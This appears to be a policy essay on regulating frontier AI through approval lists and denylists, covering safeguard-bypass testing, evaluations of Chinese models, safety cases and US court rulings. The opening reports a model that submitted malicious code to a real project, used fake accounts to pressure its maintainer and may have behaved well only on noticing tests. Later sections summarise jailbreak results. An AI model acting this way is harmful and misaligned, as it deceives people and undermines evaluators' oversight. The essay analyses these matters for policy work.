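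An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret such awareness. AISI (2026) reports that during a hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then put the model in simulated versions of the same situation. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

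A developer could excuse a bad result by arguing that the model knew the scenario wasn't real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend against accepting that excuse, and treat the bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good results are harder to judge. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, which would justify approval, or they may only have been better at noticing the test, which would not.

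### Safeguards that pass review and then fail

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous hacking requests, and gave Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, only to selected partners. Whether Fable 5 was safe enough to release therefore depended largely on how hard it was to bypass its safeguards. The system card gives results from several groups of testers:

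| Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | A bypass for single questions, later extended to some multi-step tasks but not reliably to whole ones |
| Public contest | About 100,000 attempts on an older model with similar safeguards | Two narrow bypasses |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5% of the tasks |
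| An unnamed outside partner | 30 publicly known bypass methods | No harmful answers |

No group found a universal bypass, one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks. But a regulator who saw only the first row would have judged the model very differently from one who saw only the last. By the rule of three, 2,000 submissions without a success would put the success rate below 0.15%, yet AISI's experts succeeded within hours. Success depended on who was trying and which tools they had. The contestants, for example, could not use highly automated attacks. AISI called its own results interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026.

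The export controls followed three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past the safeguards. Fable 5 had identified some software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether AISI's findings also played a part.

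Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it raises a fair point about denylists. The Amazon report was good evidence that someone could bypass the safeguards, but a ban also needs evidence that doing so gives an attacker something new, and the report was poor evidence of that.

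Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that recalling models over narrow bypasses would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* supports this, since every system the institute had tested by December 2025 was vulnerable to some form of bypass. Between model generations, the time its experts needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. A regulator could reasonably set a minimum for the effort needed to find a universal bypass, but almost no capable model would meet a rule that allowed no bypass at all.

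### Government tests of Chinese models

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models, mostly to find out how far they trail American ones. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as Digital Watch reported in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

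The GLM-5.2 assessment is the most detailed. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. It found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released four months earlier. Britain's AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months, depending on the length of the task. The estimate is more credible because the two institutes agree, although they share methods and work together.

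The results are not precise enough for a pass mark. On the test built from Chrome flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in CAISI's report and 24% in the later joint assessment of K3. A regulator who banned models that scored above 22% would have allowed GLM-5.2 based on the first report and banned it based on the second.

These tests could justify some decisions about Chinese models but not others:

- **A ban based on hacking ability alone** would be hard to defend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both on sale in the United States, scored 41% and 38% on the same test with their outer safeguards off.
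- **A ban based on ability without effective safeguards** has better support. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack. CAISI also notes that users who run the weights themselves can get around any safeguards.
- **A ban based on hidden behavior** gets no support, and neither does an approval that assumes there is none. None of the benchmarks in the report looked for hidden behavior, which was one of the reasons for the order against DeepSeek.
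- **A ban based on where user data goes** would need other evidence, because CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service.

Timing also limits how useful these tests are. CAISI dated its report July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published the weights. The institutes assessed K3 faster, during the 11 days Moonshot had planned between offering it online and publishing its weights. But the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited them to a few tests, so their overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark.

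Outsiders can examine these methods because the institutes published them. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations, but both July assessments of Chinese models still appeared. Outsiders cannot examine the classified US benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

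### Safety cases

Supporters of prior approval accept that no single test can prove safety, so they propose that the developer submit a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a case could argue that an AI is safe because it lacks dangerous hacking skills.

For Heron, the imagined model from earlier, the main claim might be that it cannot seriously help anyone to attack a company network. The developer would have to support several smaller claims:

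1. The test tasks cover the skills that such an attack needs.
2. Evaluators tried hard enough to bring those skills out.
3. Heron did not hold back because it noticed the test.
4. Users will not soon have much better tools than the evaluators had.

This lets a regulator see what the conclusion depends on and reject the weakest part. But the uncertainty adds up. If each of the four claims independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%.

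It also becomes harder to argue that models are incapable of causing serious harm as they improve. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to make novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It could not have argued that the model was incapable of hacking. A developer that can't argue inability has to argue that its safeguards work, and AISI published an example of such a safety case in 2025.

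*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a full approval system based on how the United States certifies aircraft designs. The regulator would write a list of requirements while the developer trains the model, and the two would agree on an experiment to test each one. Approval would come with conditions on how the developer may deploy the model and what the developer must do afterwards. The report lists creating reliable experiments for AI models as one of five major challenges, while aircraft engineers have had decades to work out theirs.

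### Staged release and expiring approval

A developer can gather more evidence by releasing a model in stages. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards.

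Real customers can produce far more trials than any laboratory. A million uses without a serious incident would put the incident rate below about three in a million. But the first users are often partners the developer has vetted, who are unlikely to attack anyone. A clean record among them is good evidence about the risk of accidents but very little evidence about the risk of misuse by criminals.

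Approval could also expire after a fixed period, such as six months, unless the developer repeats the tests. Retesting would help account for newly discovered abilities and could correct decisions that had become too strict. In an example from Anthropic's draft scale for rating bypasses, tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw, would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. Getting the same answer from a model today would rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

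Expiry adds to the cost of review, though, and makes developers depend on the testers. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the July incident and resumed most of its evaluation work only around October 1. If British approvals had depended on those tests, a model whose approval expired in August would have had to leave the market through no fault of its developer, or stay on it untested. A law could prepare for such pauses with a second accredited tester or a short automatic extension. For open-weight models, expiry would bind only businesses that obey the law.

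### Approval tied to safeguards and monitoring

Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a regulator that approved those weights would have approved both products. A list entry for a hosted model should therefore specify the safeguards and permitted users as well as the weights.

The regulator could also make approval depend on what the developer does when a safeguard fails. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can study bypasses, and pays outsiders to look for them. Working with the government, it trained a new filter in about two weeks. It says the filter blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but acknowledges that it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. The regulator should track wrongly blocked requests as well as bypasses, because watching only for bypasses would push developers toward ever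 stricter filters.

This is probably the best reply for hosted models, because nobody has to prove that a safeguard will never fail. But it assumes that the developer notices the failure in time, and an attacker may need to succeed only once.

It does not work for published weights, because nobody monitors their users. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked in open-weight protein models, but that fine-tuning might remove the protection.

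### Updates and new tools

An update can make a test result obsolete within weeks. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributed every gain to further training. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about five weeks after the date of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. A regulator that treated the two as one model because they share a base would have relied on test results from a model that was much weaker at hacking.

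Updates can also change a model's behavior unintentionally. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it found the model less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more likely to follow instructions to assert things it knew were false. Anthropic reportedly released this version without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time it had left the institute out (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Unlike a voluntary arrangement, an allowlist of exact versions would prevent this, but it would also delay every small improvement.

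Giving a model new tools can also make a test result obsolete. Mythos 5 could reach a real software project because AISI had given it internet access to imitate the tools an attacker would have. AISI stresses that its test conditions did not reflect how the public gets these models, but a business can also connect a model to the internet.

A regulator could therefore set a different rule for each kind of change, as the FCC does for radios. The developer of a hosted model could strengthen a safeguard immediately and report it afterwards, since waiting for permission would leave a known bypass open. Adding a tool would require new tests of what the model can do with it. A regulator would have to test open-weight models before publication, with the safeguards removed and the best available tools attached, and allow for future improvements in those tools.

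## Court rulings and proposed laws

In the United States, a company can challenge an allowlist or a denylist in court. Companies on a denylist usually argue that the government had no good reason to name them or gave them no chance to reply. An allowlist could also face a free speech challenge, because developers would need permission before publishing a model. Courts have decided many denylist cases, including two about Anthropic in 2026, but apparently none about an allowlist for AI models.

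### Statutes that name a company

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular party without a trial. The Russian security company Kaspersky relied on this rule after losing the US government as a customer. The Acting Secretary of Homeland Security imposed a ban on the company in September 2017 because Russia might exploit its access to federal computers, according to the D.C. Circuit (2018), the federal appeals court in Washington. Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018) reports that Congress then broadened the ban and wrote it into law.

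Kaspersky lost its challenge to the law because, according to Bloomberg Law, the court found that the law addressed a weakness in the government's own computer systems. A statute may name a company as long as it does not punish the company. To decide whether a law is a punishment, courts ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether it reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether Congress meant to punish. Because the law was not a punishment, Congress did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong.

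Huawei made the same argument against a 2018 law that barred federal agencies from buying its equipment or hiring contractors that relied on it. A federal judge in Texas rejected the argument in February 2020, partly because Huawei could still sell to everyone else. The law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market went further because it affected private users. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in December 2024, noting that a sale would avoid the ban. The Supreme Court then rejected a free speech challenge.

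Congress could probably ban a named AI model from government computers. A ban on private use would be harder to defend, especially if the developer could not get the ban lifted by fixing the problem.

### Notice and a chance to reply

Most of the recent rulings on agency denylists concern the Defense Department's list of "Chinese military companies". Listed companies cannot contract with the department and face other penalties. The law that created the list does not require the department to warn a company before listing it.

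In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, the D.C. Circuit ruled on August 18, 2026, that the Constitution still required the department to warn Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars, before making a final decision. The department should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Damage to a company's reputation does not create this right by itself, but Hesai had also lost the right to be considered for government contracts. It did not have to name a contract it wanted.

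The department argued that the mistake was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. The court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference. It sent the case back for a proper procedure but left Hesai on the list.

The government can delay notice if it shows a specific need. The department said that advance notice would let companies hide their ownership, but it could not explain how this applied to Hesai, which is publicly traded and was already on the list. The judges contrasted this with an older case in which the government seized a yacht that the owner could have sailed away if warned. An AI developer that is about to publish a model's weights is more like the yacht owner, because it could release them before a ban took effect. A developer that runs its model on its own servers usually could not defeat a ban this way, so an agency would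 have less reason to delay notice.

Four days before the Hesai ruling, the Chinese drone maker DJI lost a similar claim before the D.C. Circuit in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). DJI argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business. The court found that DJI had lost some customers but still led the world market. Hesai had won by arguing that it lost eligibility for contracts, an argument DJI had not properly raised.

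These protections may not cover every foreign developer. Hesai has an American subsidiary, but a company that only publishes model weights from abroad may have no constitutional right to a fair procedure in the United States.

### How much evidence a list needs

Courts ask for less evidence than a company might expect. The Defense Department had concluded that DJI was receiving help from China's military planning system, based on a news article about the benefits of a status the Chinese government had given DJI. The D.C. Circuit accepted this because the judges needed only enough evidence to satisfy a reasonable person. They also rejected DJI's complaint that the department had not listed Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which DJI considered comparable. An agency must explain why it decides similar cases differently, but nothing suggested that the department had ever considered those three.

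An AI developer that sues over its model's place on a denylist could struggle to win by pointing out that a rival's unlisted model is equally good at hacking. It would have a better case if the agency had tested both models and banned only one.

DJI won on one point: the judges found that the unclassified record did not support the department's conclusion that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. The department had blacked out its entire explanation for that conclusion. A week before that ruling, a trial judge had temporarily blocked the listing of the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the judge found factual deficiencies in all three of the department's reasons.

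Huawei challenged the FCC's decision to stop carriers from spending federal subsidies on its equipment, arguing that judging national security was not the FCC's job. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against Huawei, because the FCC has to spend the subsidies in the public interest and had consulted security agencies.

If a denylist entry is too vague, a court can reject the agency's definition of its terms, as happened in Hikvision's case. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the FCC's ban on authorizing new equipment from companies on its Covered List. Hikvision could not argue that its products did not belong on the list, because Congress had endorsed the list's contents in a later law. But the court threw out the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which covered almost anything connected to 16 broad sectors of the economy.

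More than two years later, the FCC still had not replaced the definition, according to its *Prohibit the Importation and Marketing of Previously Authorized Covered Communications Equipment* (2026). It had therefore approved none of the plans that would let Hikvision and two other companies sell new models for permitted uses. It also had to suspend part of its June 2026 ban on their older models, so sellers may still supply those for guarding critical infrastructure. The vague definition thus delayed harmless sales while leaving some of the most sensitive ones legal. Hikvision has also sued over the October 2025 rules behind the June ban, and the case was pending in June.

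### Anthropic's "supply chain risk" designation

The dispute began when the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted Anthropic's model Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On March 3, 2026, Secretary Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that there are two cases because he used two laws.

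The trial judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 but struck down only one of the two designations. The appeals court in Washington ruled against Anthropic on September 25.

| | California trial court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk under the law at issue | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whether open contract restrictions can count | No, the law is aimed at covert sabotage | Yes, whatever the company's motive |
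| Why the government acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Exclusion upheld |

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found little evidence behind the designation. The department had warned in its risk assessment that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government no longer defended that claim in court. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and the department tests each new model before using it.

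The judge also thought the stated reason was a pretext. Days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had suggested using a law that would treat the company as essential to national security. The day after the designation became final, the official who had written the risk assessment told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department had not seriously considered milder measures, although the law required it to.

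Hegseth had also told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. The government conceded that no statute allowed this. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, government lawyers described the formal designation much more narrowly. Under their reading, contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for the department under a general license.

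In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work that government users requested. There had also been a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas military operation. The majority concluded that the department could not be sure the model would perform as needed.

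The California court had taken a different view of one set of refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from the technology industry association CCIA, criticizes the majority's reading of the law. The law covers anyone who may "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" or "disrupt" its use. The majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" neutral meanings, so an openly stated restriction could qualify. Judge Henderson argued in dissent that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means.

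The dissent's reading seems better suited to AI. Almost every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so a definition that ignores motive could cover most of the industry. Such a definition also puts developers in a difficult position, because the government excluded Claude in March over limits on what the model could do, then restricted Fable 5 in June after learning of a way around its safeguards. Still, a military that depends on a model has a legitimate interest in knowing when the model will refuse a request. Even the California ruling leaves the department free to buy from someone else.

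Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to reconsider its September decision. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the decision lets the Pentagon punish American companies for refusing its demands. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until a court changes the decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain.

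### The disputed authority for the June 2026 order

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on a different power, and the government lifted it before any court ruled on it. Just Security concluded that the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but it had never used one so broadly.

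The order could be challenged on two main grounds. First, the reported concern was hacking, which does not obviously fall under a power over weapons of mass destruction. Second, it is unclear whether a chatbot's user receives an export, since the user gets answers while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Commerce Department has previously advised that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. The government could reply that the answers may contain controlled technical information, or that the law also covers some services by Americans that support foreign weapons programs.

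A company would find it hard to test these arguments in court because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies, which Anthropic used in California. The company would probably have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or clearly beyond the department's powers. Export controls therefore work as a denylist that the government can apply quickly, with weak protection for models blocked by mistake.

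### Whether requiring approval would restrict speech

A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something that no court has found unlawful. American courts are more suspicious of such rules than of penalties after publication. An allowlist would be a prior restraint if publishing a model counts as speech.

The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed a government license to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The ruling has little formal force, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code can be protected speech. But in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against posting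 a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did.

Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas nobody writes the weights and hardly anyone can learn much by reading them. However, researchers publish weights to share their findings, and a model's answers are made of words. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

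Supporters of prior approval can argue that a good procedure would save it even if weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to license every film before a cinema could show it. The court accepted that a state may review films in advance, but only under three conditions:

1. The board must either approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
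2. The court must decide quickly.
3. The board must prove that the film is unprotected.

Suppose Heron's developer wants to publish the model's weights and the regulator has 30 days to object. If the regulator does nothing, the developer may publish. If the regulator objects, it has to sue and prove that Heron is dangerous. This would be an allowlist for 30 days and a denylist after that, much like the US drug law of 1938.

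Such a procedure would work reasonably well when testers have seen Heron carry out a serious attack. It would work badly when the tests are inconclusive, because the burden of proof would favor publication. In the economic models, the case for prior approval is strongest when a release cannot be undone, but a court is also most likely to treat prior approval as a restraint on speech in those cases.

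A court might be less demanding if the regulator judged only measured abilities, such as skill at hacking, and ignored the opinions a model expresses. For permits that do not depend on what people say, the Supreme Court requires only clear standards and access to court review. A secret standard would probably fail that test, and a rule like China's that models avoid certain political subjects would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

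The government could also argue that the danger is too great to wait. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so higher courts never settled the question. Requiring approval for hosted models would be easier to defend than requiring approval to publish weights, because the government could present it as regulating a commercial service.

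### Proposals compared by their default rule

In 2023, members of both parties and parts of the industry supported licensing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models. In April 2024, Mitt Romney and three other senators suggested a narrower system that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and addressed only biological, chemical, nuclear and hacking risks. A low-risk model could have received a license for open release, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers.

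*Certified Safe*, a proposal based on aircraft certification, recommends that a developer get permission before training a large model, based on a timeline, security measures and a forecast of what the model will be able to do. One reason is that a company could otherwise use a dangerous model internally without ever applying to deploy it. Another is that thieves could steal the model before the regulator had examined it.

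None of these proposals became law. Later ones mostly give the government less power to refuse a release.

| Proposal | May a company release a model that nobody has assessed? |
|---|---|
| Blumenthal and Hawley's framework (2023) | No, if it is an advanced general-purpose model |
| Romney and colleagues' framework (2024) | No, if it is above the computing threshold |
| *Certified Safe* (2024) | No, and the company also needs permission to train a large model |
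| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | No, the developer of an advanced model must first take part in federal testing |
| No Adversarial AI Act (2025) | Yes, but federal agencies could not use listed foreign models |
| Dean Ball's private certification (2025) | Yes, but certification would bring protection from some lawsuits |

Hawley and Blumenthal's Risk Evaluation Act comes closest to the earlier licensing plans. It would fine a company at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without joining a Department of Energy testing program. The company would have to take part and hand over information before deploying, but its model would not have to reach a minimum score. Congress could add one later, once evaluators had agreed on what it should be.

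Under the No Adversarial AI Act, the council that advises on supply chain bans would list AI from companies tied to countries such as China and Russia. Agencies could request exceptions, such as for research, and a company could get off the list by proving it did not belong there. The Kaspersky ruling suggests that such a law would survive a challenge, since the law would protect the government's own systems.

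Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed that the government authorize private organizations to set safety standards and audit developers who volunteer. A certified developer would be protected from some lawsuits over what its customers do with a model, but would lose that protection if it broke the standards. The government would keep an allowlist of auditors instead of models. This would need far fewer officials, but auditors might compete for customers by being lenient, as some of the FCC's laboratories appear to have done. Under Shavell's model, protection from lawsuits would also remove an incentive for developers to take care.

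Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Polls show support for AI rules in general, which is not the same as support for licensing. In a spring 2025 survey of US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The question did not cover approval before release, so supporters of either an allowlist or a denylist could have given the first answer.

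### State laws that require disclosure

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. These laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank. None of them uses an allowlist or a denylist.

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own plan.

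Alarming test results would not stop a release, as under the registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure also creates evidence that a denylist agency could use later, and it lets officials learn which tests are worth requiring before they design an allowlist.

Disclosure rules can restrict speech too, because they force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Reports on a model's hacking ability should be easier to defend in court, since they mostly state facts about a product. A state that demanded a developer's opinions on contested political questions would be more likely to lose.
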